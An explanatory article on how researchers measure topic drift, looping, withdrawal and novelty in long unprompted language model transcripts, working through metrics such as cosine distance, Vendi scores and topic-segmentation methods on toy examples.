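# Measuring topic switching and novelty over long unstructured language model transcripts

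## What would boredom look like in a transcript?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark), picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Most people use such a model by sending a request and getting a reply, but researchers also let models run with no request, sometimes for hundreds of turns, and study the output. A free-running transcript is text that a model produces with no task and with little or no new input from outside. Some of these transcripts stay on one project from beginning to end. Others wander from subject to subject, keep returning to a few phrases, or shrink until a turn contains a single emoji or nothing. Whether any of this should be called boredom depends on what boredom does and on what else could produce the same patterns.

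A run is one complete transcript generated from one starting prompt. A turn is one message in a run, or one cycle when a model works alone. The model works from the text in its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens. When a transcript outgrows the window, software has to drop the older text, summarise it or store it elsewhere. In a free-running transcript, the window soon fills with the model's own writing, so every turn builds on earlier turns, including their faults. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) gives an idea of how strong this effect can be. The experimenters had models write long narratives passage by passage, feeding the output back in, and looked for passages that lost track of the narrative, became incoherent or started to sound like a chatbot. After ten clean passages, 82% of continuations were also clean, compared with 28% after ten faulty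 ones.

### Three ways to leave a model alone

The simplest set-up lets a model continue its own text. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) used 36 openings that name no subject, such as "Actually," or a bare punctuation mark. Sixteen models continued these openings until they produced an end-of-text token or reached a limit of 4,096 tokens. Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, the hidden formatting that casts a model as an assistant answering a user. With the template in place, models often answered an opening like "Let's think step by step." with only a short question about what the user would like to think through.

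A second common design connects two copies of one model, so that each copy's output becomes the other's input. The 2026 Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes runs of 30 turns from five starting prompts, including "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has done the same on a larger scale. Its test summary, *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, lists 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) instead paired two different models and capped each message at 50 tokens, which left sentences unfinished for the other model to complete. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran three instances together for 1,000 rounds with no topic, goal or role, giving each instance a buffer of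 recent dialogue and a searchable store of older exchanges.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran agents in repeated cycles and told each one that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent received its final answer from each cycle as a private note in the next, and a database kept whatever it stored. A human operator replied to messages but did not start conversations. Each of six models did three runs of ten cycles. In seven of the 18 runs, the agent took on projects with plans and deliverables. In four it experimented on its own workings, and in the other seven it philosophized about its own nature.

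None of these setups is entirely free of instructions. Szeider's prompt describes the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and tells it to choose proactively what to explore, so an agent that moves to a new subject may be following instructions. In the two-copy runs of the Alignment Forum post, the system prompt told both sides to be a helpful assistant, which makes it likely that each will keep asking how it can help the other.

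### Putting a number on a change of subject

Software needs some way to tell that two differently worded passages are about the same thing. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers (often a thousand or more) that a separate model computes from a passage, so that passages of similar meaning get similar lists. If we treat each list as an arrow from a common origin, the angle between two arrows shows how far apart the meanings are. Cosine distance turns that angle into a single number:

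distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and |a| is the length of arrow a. Arrows that point the same way have distance 0, and arrows at right angles have distance 1. For example, the two-number lists (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6 and therefore a distance of 0.4.

Kong and colleagues split each run into blocks of ten rounds and measured each block's distance from the previous block (adjacent distance) and from the first block of the run (distance from start). Both measures are needed because a text can move far from its starting point through small changes, or change a lot between blocks and still end up close to where it began. Szeider used the same calculation to trigger a warning. When an agent's reflections passed 70% or 80% cosine similarity (distances of 0.3 and 0.2), the software notified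 the agent but let it continue. Runs of ten cycles rarely triggered the warning.

### Boredom as a role

Psychologists have variously traced boredom to a lack of meaning, failing attention and the wrong level of arousal. Andreas Elpidorou's *Boredom and Cognitive Engagement* defends a functional theory, which defines boredom by what it does. On this view, boredom begins when an agent finds its present mental engagement unsatisfactory, and it pushes the agent towards engagement that satisfies. Engagement is satisfactory when the agent is paying attention to something and finds the mental burden of continuing acceptable. That burden depends partly on what else the agent could be doing. Because the theory defines boredom by its role, whatever material fills that role, Elpidorou allows that animals and even machines could be bored.

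Elpidorou and the psychologist James Danckert also argue, in their 2023 review *In search of boredom*, that boredom signals a departure from a "Goldilocks" zone of engagement. On their account, an agent that can be bored must have a desired level of engagement, monitor its actual level, and compare the two. Elpidorou's *Boredom as Cognitive Allostasis* compares this mechanism to a thermostat, which has a set range, a sensor, a comparator and something to switch on when the temperature leaves that range. Nobody thinks a thermostat is bored, but it shows that a machine can have the right kind of structure. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl also settles into a steady state, but nothing in it compares its position with a target. Someone who has only a transcript must tell these two kinds of system apart by where they end up.

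If a language model did contain something with this role, it should be more likely to change the subject as the current one yields less new material. The new subject should then yield more than the old one did, because in Elpidorou's account boredom functions to remove its own cause.

Elpidorou sums up the desire in boredom as "Do something else!", without specifying what, so a turn that breaks off and searches for a topic would fit the theory as well as one that moves directly to a new topic. Bored people also sometimes rework what they are already doing, for instance by making a game of it. In a transcript, that might appear as a switch from essay to dialogue or a self-imposed rule, which a count of topic changes would miss because the topic stays the same.

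Boredom should also depend on what else there is to do. Danckert and Elpidorou describe an experiment in which people had nothing to do but think. Some sat in an empty room, and others sat in a room where they could see things to do, including a half-finished Lego puzzle, but weren't allowed to touch them. The second group reported more boredom. A model that left its subject sooner when the prompt mentioned other activities would fit the theory, but a model trained to follow instructions might just as well treat the mention as a hint to change the subject.

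On this theory, you cannot tell from a novelty score alone whether a transcript shows boredom. Repetition isn't always boring, since people sit contentedly through religious rituals and comedy routines that depend on it. Novel material can also be boring, as Danckert and Elpidorou expect both monotony and sheer unpredictability to bore because neither lets an agent extract anything meaningful.

Apathy and frustration resemble boredom, but Elpidorou distinguishes them by what they do. Frustration keeps an agent working at an obstacle. Apathy is a loss of motivation, without any desire to do something else, and Elpidorou concedes that the functional theory would be false if we had good reason to call a wholly apathetic state boredom. The distinction is harder to apply when the agent can't leave. A worker on a long shift may stay bored until boredom gives way to resignation. A model required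 to produce 30 turns can't leave either, so flat text late in a run could mean that a regulator failed or that the model never had one.

These predictions do not assume that the model feels anything. In humans, Elpidorou argues, the unpleasantness of boredom is part of the mechanism because it helps drive people out of dull situations. But a distance between embeddings can arise without a feeling and cannot reveal one. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats motivation similarly, examining models' self-reports, performance, effort and choices between two tasks without taking a position on inner experience. Tests borrowed from animal research start from the same position. However, Elpidorou warns that inputs and outputs, without an account of what links them, amount to "the rudiments of a behaviorist account", and a transcript offers little more than the outputs. "Disengagement"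 is therefore a safer word than "boredom" for what a transcript can show. It means reduced investment in the current activity, visible as thinner output, attempts to stop or shifts towards something else.

### Two opposite meanings

Writers on AI have used "boredom" to mean nearly opposite things. *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?* (Strix, 2025), a blog post in the voice of an AI agent built on Claude, uses it to mean a model's collapse into repetition when no new input arrives, and leaves open whether anything experiences it. In *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2018), boredom prompts an artificial agent to act. The agents in that study had to learn a model of their world by acting in it, and those with a boredom mechanism consistently did better than other curious agents.

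In the functional theory, repetition may bring on boredom, but boredom itself is the push to do something else. By that definition, a run that repeats one sentence fifty times is either not bored or has boredom that isn't working, though it would count as extremely bored if boredom meant the repetition itself. The 2018 agents had boredom because their designers built it in. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) contrasts internal rewards for individual actions, the usual device in research on artificial curiosity, with language-model agents that write out whole goals for themselves in ordinary language. If a language model has anything that plays the role of boredom, it probably picked it up in training, so we can't point to a line of code that produces it.

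In everyday speech, "bored" also suggests the caricature of a listless employee. *Don't Ask* (2026) contains a prompt that tells a model to be a bored assistant, with minimal replies, a flat tone and little curiosity. On Elpidorou's account, that is closer to apathy. Tone is weak evidence of boredom because a model can write this way on request, and the word "bored" is weak evidence too. In one run from *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a copy of xAI's model Grok, playing a human user, opened by complaining of being bored at work over a spreadsheet. Several turns later, the pair were absorbed in discussing fantasy football and bratwurst recipes.

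### Five patterns

It helps to first describe what the text does without calling it boredom. The lines in this table are made up, as are the runs they come from, which all began with lighthouses.

| Pattern | What the text does | An earlier line | A later line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained engagement | Stays on a subject and keeps adding to it | "The lamp floated on mercury, so one keeper could turn it." | "Mercury gives off vapour, which may explain the tales of mad keepers." |
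| Drift | Changes subject gradually or at random, however long the subject has lasted | "Keepers logged the weather in neat columns." | "Railway timetables used neat columns too, and the early ones were full of errors." |
| Looping | Returns to the same words or ideas in a cycle | "The light endures, and so does the watch." | "The watch endures, and so does the light." |
| Switching after a subject is used up | Leaves once the subject has little left to give, then picks up again | "Lamp, lens, keepers: I am only rephrasing now." | "How does a swarm of bees settle on a new nest?" |
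| Withdrawal | Thins out or tries to stop, with nothing put in its place | "Lighthouses were useful. That is all." | "Done." |

Sustained engagement can look monotonous. One of Szeider's agents, running OpenAI's o3, stayed with ant colonies and the algorithms they inspire for all ten cycles, but its work moved from the way ants lay trails to an algorithm of its own, then to code, then to four bugs in the code. Staying on a topic doesn't show that a model likes it, though. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *models have some pretty funny attractor states* compares a model settled in one topic to a person who finishes a bowl of potato chips despite being full.

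A looping transcript can repeat the same words exactly or repeat the same idea in different words. Kwon and Zou count a stretch of text as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters repeats at least five times in a row and the repeats fill at least 5% of the output. In more than 96% of such cases, the repetition continued until the output reached the token limit. This rule would miss a run in the Alignment Forum post where two copies of the open model OLMo kept wishing each other farewell, with harbours, tides and stars in slightly different words each time. Withdrawal can also turn into looping. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 agreed that their conversation had reached its natural end, then traded empty messages because the set-up kept prompting them for more turns.

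Drift and switching are the hardest pair to separate, and two lines of text are not enough to do it. A sentence like "I am only rephrasing now" is suggestive, but a model can produce it out of habit. Under drift, the chance of leaving a subject is the same after three turns as after thirty, whereas under switching it rises as the subject is exhausted. To tell which is happening, one would have to collect many departures from many runs and check how long each subject had lasted and how exhausted it was. Szeider mentions project-building agents that moved to new domains when they reached saturation, but doesn't give a count. Even a rising chance could have other causes. Another LessWrong commenter notes that people have to keep hunger, cold and sleep in balance, and that these needs alone would eventually force a change of topic.

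## How is the novelty of a transcript scored?

A novelty score measures how much of a transcript, or a stretch of one, is new and how much is repetition. Computing one requires choosing what to compare (words or meanings) and what to compare it with (the previous turn, the first turn, everything so far, or another run). Different choices can rank the same transcripts in opposite orders, as four miniature transcripts show. Each letter stands for one turn on one topic. AAAA never changes topic, AABB changes once, ABAB alternates between two topics, and ABCD starts a new topic every turn. We give two turns a similarity of 1 if they share a topic and 0 if they don't. Real text is messier, but this simplification lets us work out every score by hand.

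### Counting words

The simplest scores ignore meaning. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and distinct-n is the share of a text's n-grams that differ from one another:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

If each letter is a single word, distinct-1 is 1/4 for AAAA, 1 for ABCD and 1/2 for both AABB and ABAB. Distinct-2 separates AABB from ABAB. ABAB scores 2/3 because it contains the pair AB twice, while AABB scores 1, the same score as ABCD, because its pairs AA, AB and BB are all different. Distinct-n also falls as a text grows, because English keeps reusing words like "the" and "of", so it only allows fair comparisons between samples of equal length.

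Kong and colleagues count vocabulary cumulatively. If U₁ is the set of different words in the first block, U₂ the set in the second and so on, the vocabulary after w blocks is the size of all these sets combined:

L(w) = |U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ … ∪ U_w|

This count can never fall, so a rising curve means little until we know how fast it would rise anyway. As a yardstick, Kong and colleagues imagine a text whose words come at random, in the same proportions as in the actual run. If word v makes up a fraction p(v) of the run, the expected vocabulary after n words is

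E(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p(v))ⁿ], summed over all words v.

In rounds 801 to 1,000, their transcripts introduced 0.700 new words per 100, against 0.348 expected from random text. Much of this surplus might come from a bias in the comparison. A word that occurs exactly once in a long run has only about a 63% chance of appearing in a random text of the same length, so the random text should end with a smaller vocabulary than the run, regardless of the run's content. Shuffling the run's own words would avoid this bias.

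A transcript can also add new words without adding new ideas. One that moves from "lamp" to "beacon" to "lantern" gains three words but perhaps no ideas, and random gibberish would score even higher on a count of new words.

Compression is another way to measure repetition. A program such as gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies, so repetitive text shrinks more. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that fast compression programs capture much the same information as slower scores based on n-gram overlap. It recommends reporting the ratio with two scores that correlate weakly with it: the repetition of long n-grams, and Self-BLEU, which measures how much each text in a set overlaps with the others.

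To find out how much of a new block was already in the transcript, Kong and colleagues compress the history with and without it:

cost of new block = size of compressed (history + block) − size of compressed history

Dividing the block's original size by its compressed size given the history produces a ratio that rises as the block becomes more redundant. A high ratio might only mean that the text has become formulaic and would compress well after any history. Kong and colleagues therefore substituted histories from other runs of the same model, and shuffled or reversed versions of the run's own history. The true history's advantage over all three substitutes grew from early to late blocks. However, gzip only searches the last 32 kilobytes of text, or roughly 5,000 English words, so in a long run it misses anything the model repeats from further back. It also misses almost all paraphrase.

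### The similarity matrix

Scores based on embeddings are meant to catch paraphrase. The fullest record they provide is a self-similarity matrix S, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the cosine similarity of turns i and j. For AABB and ABAB it looks like this:

```
AABB         ABAB
1 1 0 0      1 0 1 0
1 1 0 0      0 1 0 1
0 0 1 1      1 0 1 0
0 0 1 1      0 1 0 1
```

In a plot of the matrix, a topic that lasts shows up as a solid square on the diagonal, and a loop shows up as stripes parallel to it. The two distances from the previous section, and the average over all pairs, each use part of this table:

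adjacent distance at turn t = 1 − S(t, t−1)

distance from start at turn t = 1 − S(t, 1)

mean pairwise similarity = average of S(i, j) over all pairs with i < j

Averaged over a transcript, adjacent distance is 0 for AAAA, 1/3 for AABB, and 1 for both ABAB and ABCD, so a loop between two topics scores the same as a transcript that never repeats itself. Grouping turns into blocks can reverse the ranking of AABB and ABAB. If we average the embeddings of two turns at a time, ABAB becomes two identical blocks with a distance of 0, while the two blocks of AABB are at distance 1. The ten-round blocks that Kong and colleagues use would therefore make a short loop look like a transcript that stays on one topic. That is arguably the better description, but it depends as much on the block size as on the transcript.

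Distance from start has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't measure whether later turns differ from each other. A transcript ABBB would score 1 at every turn after the first, just as ABCD would. When the curve levels off, the transcript may have settled on one topic, or it may be moving among topics that are equally far from the first. The score also depends heavily on the contents of the first block. Kong and colleagues used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to push a model towards more varied meanings. The training raised the distance from the first ten rounds by 0.403, but most of that gain came from one early jump, since the gain measured from the second ten rounds was 0.094 and no longer statistically significant.

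Mean pairwise similarity ignores order, so it is 1/3 for both AABB and ABAB. It also changes little once a transcript covers many topics. In a long transcript that divides its time equally among m topics, the mean pairwise distance is close to 1 − 1/m, so going from ten topics to twenty raises it only from about 0.90 to 0.95.

A loop is easier to find by averaging the similarity between turns a fixed number of steps apart. In ABAB, this average is 0 for turns one step apart and 1 for turns two steps apart. A real loop may have a longer or less regular cycle, so the calculation has to cover many step sizes.

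### The Vendi score

The Vendi score avoids the crowding by expressing diversity as a number of items. Friedman and Dieng, who introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), took the idea from ecology, where a habitat dominated by one species counts as less diverse than a habitat with the same species in equal numbers. Let K be the similarity matrix of n items, with 1s on its diagonal. The score depends on the eigenvalues of K/n, written λ₁ to λₙ, which describe how the items spread over independent directions of meaning. When the items form separate groups of identical members, each group contributes one eigenvalue equal to its share of the items, and the remaining eigenvalues are 0. As *VendiRL* (2025) explains, dividing K by n makes the eigenvalues sum to 1. We can then treat them as probabilities and take their Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly probability is spread. The Vendi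 score is the exponential of that entropy:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where terms with λᵢ = 0 count as 0.

AAAA has a single non-zero eigenvalue, 1, so its entropy is 0 and its score is 1. AABB has two eigenvalues of 1/2, an entropy of ln 2 and a score of 2. ABCD has four eigenvalues of 1/4 and a score of 4. ABAB scores 2, like AABB, because reordering the items leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

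The score need not be a whole number. Two turns with a cosine similarity of 0.6 give eigenvalues of 0.8 and 0.2 and a score of about 1.65. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) describes a set with score v as being as diverse as v completely dissimilar samples. The score is also lower when topics take up unequal numbers of turns. AAAB scores 1.75, which is lower than AABB, although both contain two unrelated topics.

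How heavily a rare topic should count is a matter of choice. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family with an adjustable order q:

Vendi_q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The ordinary score is the limit as q approaches 1. The score for AAAB falls to 1.6 at q = 2 and approaches 1.33 as q goes to infinity, where only the largest eigenvalue matters. If a transcript returns to one theme after every short excursion, the excursions add little to the score at high q.

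Kong and colleagues divide the score by the number of items, n, which is its maximum. The result still depends on n: AABB gets 2/4 = 0.5, but AAAABBBB gets only 2/8 = 0.25, although both split evenly between the same two topics. Samples must therefore be of equal size. To compare the early and late parts of a run, Kong and colleagues drew ten blocks of exactly 16 tokens from each, repeated the draw 200 times and averaged the scores. To compare models with Reddit discussions, they used sets of twenty chunks of 100 tokens. Model text scored about 0.7 in the first analysis and about 0.25 in the second, so a normalized Vendi score means little without its block size and sample size. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that computing time generally grows with the cube of the number of items, which is no problem for a thousand turns but a serious one for a hundred thousand.

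### Comparing one run with another

All the scores so far can be high for a model that produces the same varied transcript every time. To check for that, Kong and colleagues compare independent runs at the same point in time:

cross-run distance at block w = average of 1 − cos(e_iw, e_jw) over all pairs of runs i and j

Here e_iw is the embedding of block w in run i. Two runs that both follow the topic sequence ABCD have a cross-run distance of 0, while AAAA and BBBB have a distance of 1, although neither changes topic. Timing also matters, so ABCD and BCDA are at distance 1 on every turn despite covering the same four topics. A high value is not necessarily good. In the reinforcement learning experiment, the distance between runs rose because each run fell into its own repetitive nonsense.

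These experiments usually use three runs, which give only three pairs of runs to compare. When Kong and colleagues increased the number of runs from three to six, the average standard error of the cross-run distance fell from 0.066 to 0.033.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compares model text with human text using a score called MAUVE. MAUVE clusters embedded utterances from both sources and compares how often each source appears in each cluster. A score near 1 means that the two samples are statistically indistinguishable. The score measures resemblance to human text rather than novelty, so a perfect imitation of dull human conversation would also score 1.

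The table lists the values for the four miniature transcripts. In the compression row, we assume an ideal program that stores each topic once and repeats it without adding to the compressed size.

| Score | AAAA | AABB | ABAB | ABCD | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | Order; paraphrase |
| Distinct-2 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | Topics that last; paraphrase |
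| Final vocabulary | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Old ideas in new words |
| Compression ratio (high = repetitive) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Paraphrase |
| Mean adjacent distance | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | Returns to earlier topics |
| Mean distance from start | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | Movement after leaving the first topic |
| Mean pairwise similarity | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | Order; differences between very varied texts |
| Similarity two turns apart | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Loops with other cycle lengths |
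| Vendi score | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Order |

No row has a different value for each of the four transcripts. Adjacent distance and the Vendi score together distinguish all four, so a study that reports only one of them misses differences the other would show.

### Novelty against everything said so far

A single score for a whole run cannot show whether a subject had stopped yielding new material before the model left it. For that, we need to score each turn against all earlier turns. If a turn scores 1 when its topic is new and 0 otherwise, ABAB gives 1, 1, 0, 0, because the last two turns return to old topics. AABB gives 1, 0, 1, 0, because the first topic stops yielding new material before the model switches to a new one. The functional theory of boredom predicts this order, though four turns are far too few to rule out drift.

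Chen, Lau and Frermann (2026), in *CIG*, study how much each contribution to a public discussion adds to what the group already understands, which they call conversational information gain. One of their measures is purely lexical. Let N be the set of content words in a turn that have not occurred earlier in the conversation, with inflected forms reduced to their dictionary form. Then

new words = |N|

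new-word density = |N| / number of content words in the turn

They do the same with named entities, such as people, places and organisations, dividing the number of new entities in the turn by the number of distinct entities in it.

Their other measure uses a memory of claims. A language model first breaks each turn into short statements that make sense on their own. For each statement, the software retrieves the most similar ones in memory, and a language model judges how they relate to it. If the memory contains "The lamp floated" and the same speaker adds "The lamp floated on mercury," the new statement implies the old one and is more specific, so the software updates the entry. A rewording or a vaguer version changes nothing, a contradiction replaces the old entry, and an unrelated statement becomes a new entry. The novelty of a turn is the number of additions and updates it causes.

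Chen and colleagues tested these measures on 80 excerpts from television debates and community meetings, and had people rate the information gain of each contribution from 1 to 4. The number of memory changes correlated with the ratings at 0.720, only slightly higher than the contribution's length in words, at 0.697. The correlation was 0.601 for the number of new words and 0.419 for the number of new named entities. The raters had read summaries generated from the same memory, which could have favoured the memory-based measure, but the pattern was similar when GPT-5 rated the contributions using the full transcript.

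Two of the memory's rules would make repetition in a free-running transcript look new. To preserve disagreements, the software always adds a statement from a different speaker, even if someone else has already made it. Two copies of a model that echo each other would therefore seem to produce new information until the second copy had repeated everything the first one said. Treating both copies as one speaker fixes this. The software also overwrites a claim when a later statement contradicts it. A model that alternates between a claim and its denial would trigger an update every time, so the ABAB loop would again look novel. Keeping the overwritten claims in an archive would solve this.

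We can also measure novelty against the past without extracting claims, by taking the distance from each turn to its closest earlier turn:

novelty at turn t = minimum of 1 − S(t, j) over all j < t

On the miniature transcripts, this score gives the same series as counting new topics, if we set the first turn to 1. In real text, the score tends to fall over time even if the model picks its subjects at random, because later turns have more earlier turns they could resemble by chance.

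### Learning what counts as different

Embedding scores don't determine how far apart two passages must be to count as different. *NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgement to decide. It defines two answers as functionally equivalent unless a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with the same plot and new character names counts as the same story. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of model outputs by this standard and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them.

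To score a set of k outputs, the classifier compares each new output with a random member of every existing class. The output joins the first class that matches, or starts a new one if none does. The score, distinct_k, is the final number of classes. With a perfect classifier, our four transcripts would score 1, 2, 2 and 4, as they do on the Vendi score. Each transcript's sequence of class labels would also preserve the order of its outputs.

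Real classifiers make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report 79% accuracy on the 100 remaining pairs in their main text and 71% in an appendix. They only needed to sort ten answers at a time, but errors build up in a long transcript. Suppose the classifier wrongly matches 20% of pairs that are really different, and its errors are independent. A new idea compared with ten existing classes then has an 89% chance of being wrongly placed in one of them. The number of classes would level off even if new ideas kept appearing. Anyone using this method on long runs should first measure the false-match rate on turns from the same run.

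### Does embedding distance track meaning?

Kong and colleagues checked their distances against ratings from two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They divided the more than 1.1 million possible pairs of their 1,500 ten-round blocks into five equal groups by distance and drew 40 pairs from each. The two models rated the resulting 200 pairs for similarity of meaning, from 1 to 5, and overlap of the main topic, from 1 to 3. Neither was told the distances, which model had written the text or what the study was about.

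The evaluators rated pairs as less similar when the distance between them was greater. The Spearman correlation between distance and similarity rating, which compares rank orders and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.861 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.717 for Claude Opus 5. The correlations for topic overlap were −0.751 and −0.731. The two evaluators gave the same similarity rating to 68% of pairs, and most of their other ratings were close. Both are language models and may make some of the same errors as the embedding.

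This is good evidence that the distance separates blocks that differ a lot in content, but weaker evidence that it captures changes within a run. The blocks came from 15 runs of 100 blocks each, so about 93% of possible pairs join two different runs, and a sample of 200 should contain only about 13 pairs from the same run. Adjacent distance and distance from start use only pairs from the same run, where the differences are usually smaller and harder to rank. A better check would be to have human readers rate neighbouring blocks from the same run.

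In another check, Kong and colleagues assigned nearly 104,000 utterances to topics with a statistical model that uses only word counts. The mean embedding distance was 0.412 for pairs on the same topic and 0.677 for pairs on different topics. The embedding does reflect topic, but these averages are much closer together than the 0 and 1 in our example. If we use these averages as the distances in the four transcripts, the Vendi scores change from 1, 2, 2 and 4 to about 2.6, 3.1, 3.1 and 3.5. A transcript that never leaves its topic now appears to contain more than two and a half distinct items, and a small drop in a Vendi score may correspond to a large loss of variety.

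Measures of similarity in meaning barely detect some kinds of repetition. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tagged human and model replies to people in distress for ten tactics, such as giving advice, asking a question or validating a feeling. They then calculated how often a tactic used in one reply returned in the next. The rate was 0.27 for human supporters and between 0.50 and 0.56 for GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Yet BERTScore, an embedding-based measure of similarity, was nearly the same for consecutive human replies (0.865) and consecutive model replies (0.858 to 0.860). Part of the difference in tactics comes from how often models use a tactic overall, since a model that gives advice in most of its replies will often do so twice in a row. But a tactic was also much more likely to appear in a model's reply if it had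 appeared in the previous one, which was hardly true of human replies. A free-running transcript could likewise change its subject every turn while each reply still praises the last idea, extends it and ends with a question.

All these distances also depend on the embedding model. Kong and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and their figures do not carry over to other models. Some embedding models place all text within a narrow cone, so even unrelated sentences have a high cosine similarity. A fixed threshold such as Szeider's 80% warning level would then trigger constantly with one model and almost never with another. Embedding models also differ in how much weight they give to topic, style and format. *The Vendi Score* makes the related point that when two similarity functions capture different kinds of variation, a score based on their average can exceed the average of their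 separate scores. To guard against dependence on one embedding model, researchers can compute every distance with at least two and trust only differences that appear with all of them. They can also report where each result falls between two reference values from the same embedding model, one for paraphrases of a single passage and one for passages on unrelated subjects.

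## How are topic shifts found and counted?

A topic shift is a point where the subject of a transcript changes. To count shifts, we first have to decide where each one occurs. Software can compare the text on either side of a possible boundary, sort turns into clusters, or use a language model to label them. These methods often find different shifts in the same transcript, and so do human readers.

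### Finding the boundaries

Most automatic methods descend from an algorithm that Hearst (1997), in *TextTiling*, designed for magazine articles and similar explanatory prose. It assumes that a new subject brings new vocabulary. The program cuts the text into strings of 20 words, ignores common words such as "the" and reduces the rest to their roots. At each gap between two strings, it compares the ten strings before the gap with the ten after it by taking the cosine of their word counts. A change of subject should appear as a valley in the resulting curve, and the program scores each valley by its depth:

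depth = (peak on the left − valley) + (peak on the right − valley)

If similarity falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and climbs back to 0.5, the depth is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The program draws a boundary wherever the depth exceeds the text's average depth minus one standard deviation, or minus half a standard deviation for fewer boundaries.

A cutoff that adapts to each text suits articles, which nearly always have subtopics, but it works poorly for free-running transcripts. Even a run that stays on one subject has small valleys, and some of them will pass a cutoff based on their own average. A looping run and a wandering run could then get similar numbers of boundaries, so comparing runs requires one fixed cutoff for all of them.

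Later versions replace the word counts with embeddings, so that a paraphrase no longer looks like a new subject. Schmidt, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of topic exploration in conversation*, had 1,505 people mark topic shifts in 200 video calls between strangers. The similarity between one window of ten utterances and the next dropped sharply where readers had marked a shift. With windows of 15 or 20 utterances, the drop was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because wider windows often contain another shift. A single turn by a language model can run to hundreds of words and cover several topics, so turns may need to be split into smaller blocks first.

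Clustering gives every turn a topic label, and each change of label counts as a shift. The labels also show when a transcript returns to an earlier topic, which boundaries alone can't show. However, when turns lie between two clusters, the label can flip back and forth while the subject stays the same.

A language model can also label topic shifts. In *Def-DTS* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), a model summarises the text just before and after each turn, then classifies the turn as commenting, answering, developing the topic, introducing a related but different topic, or changing the topic completely. Only the last two count as shifts. The paper reports F1, which combines the share of predicted boundaries that are right with the share of true boundaries found, and equals 1 for a perfect result. On short everyday conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.699 with this procedure and 0.185 with a plain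 prompt, while TextTiling scored 0.204. On conversations made by splicing unrelated dialogues together, the procedure scored 0.979, so spliced text is a much easier test than natural conversation. *Topic Segmentation Using Generative Language Models* (2026) also found that prompting a model beat comparing sentence embeddings.

Those everyday conversations averaged about 16 turns. In *Zero-Shot Cue-Grounded Topic Segmentation of Spoken Documents*, Choi, Jeon and Kang (2026) tested several methods on six collections of longer transcripts, five of meetings and one of YouTube videos. Their own method prompts a language model to quote phrases that open a new topic, such as "Next, let's discuss staffing." If the model judges these cues unreliable, it rereads the transcript to look for changes in content. The table gives results per 100 true boundaries. A predicted boundary counts as correct if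 it falls within two sentences of a true one.

| Method | Correct | False | Total predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextTiling | 62 | 1,362 | 1,423 |
| Drops in embedding similarity | 13 | 72 | 85 |
| Procedure of Lee and colleagues | 46 | 351 | 397 |
| Method of Choi and colleagues | 56 | 58 | 114 |

The embedding method predicts 85 boundaries for every 100 real ones, so its shift rate would look about right even though it puts most of its boundaries in the wrong place. Measuring how long topics last, or studying what happens just before a shift, requires accurate positions as well as an accurate count.

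### Scoring against human boundaries

With exact matching, F1 is the same whether a boundary is one turn off or twenty. Two other scores give partial credit for near misses, and *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation* (Pevzner and Hearst, 2002) explains both. The older one, Pk, is based on whether two turns that are k turns apart belong to the same topic, where k is half the average topic length in the human version. This is checked at each position in the transcript. Pk is the share of positions where the software's answer differs from the human's, so 0 is perfect.

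Pevzner and Hearst proposed WindowDiff, which compares the number of boundaries between the two turns:

WindowDiff = (number of positions i where b_human(i, i+k) ≠ b_software(i, i+k)) / (N − k)

N is the number of turns, and b(i, i+k) is the number of boundaries between turns i and i+k. If a human reader divides 50 turns into five topics of ten turns each, k is 5 and there are 45 positions to check. Typical errors then receive the following penalties.

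| Error by the software | Pk | WindowDiff |
|---|---|---|
| One boundary is a turn late | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| One boundary is missing | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| One extra boundary, a turn after a real one | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| No boundaries at all | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| A boundary after every turn | 0.56 | 1.00 |

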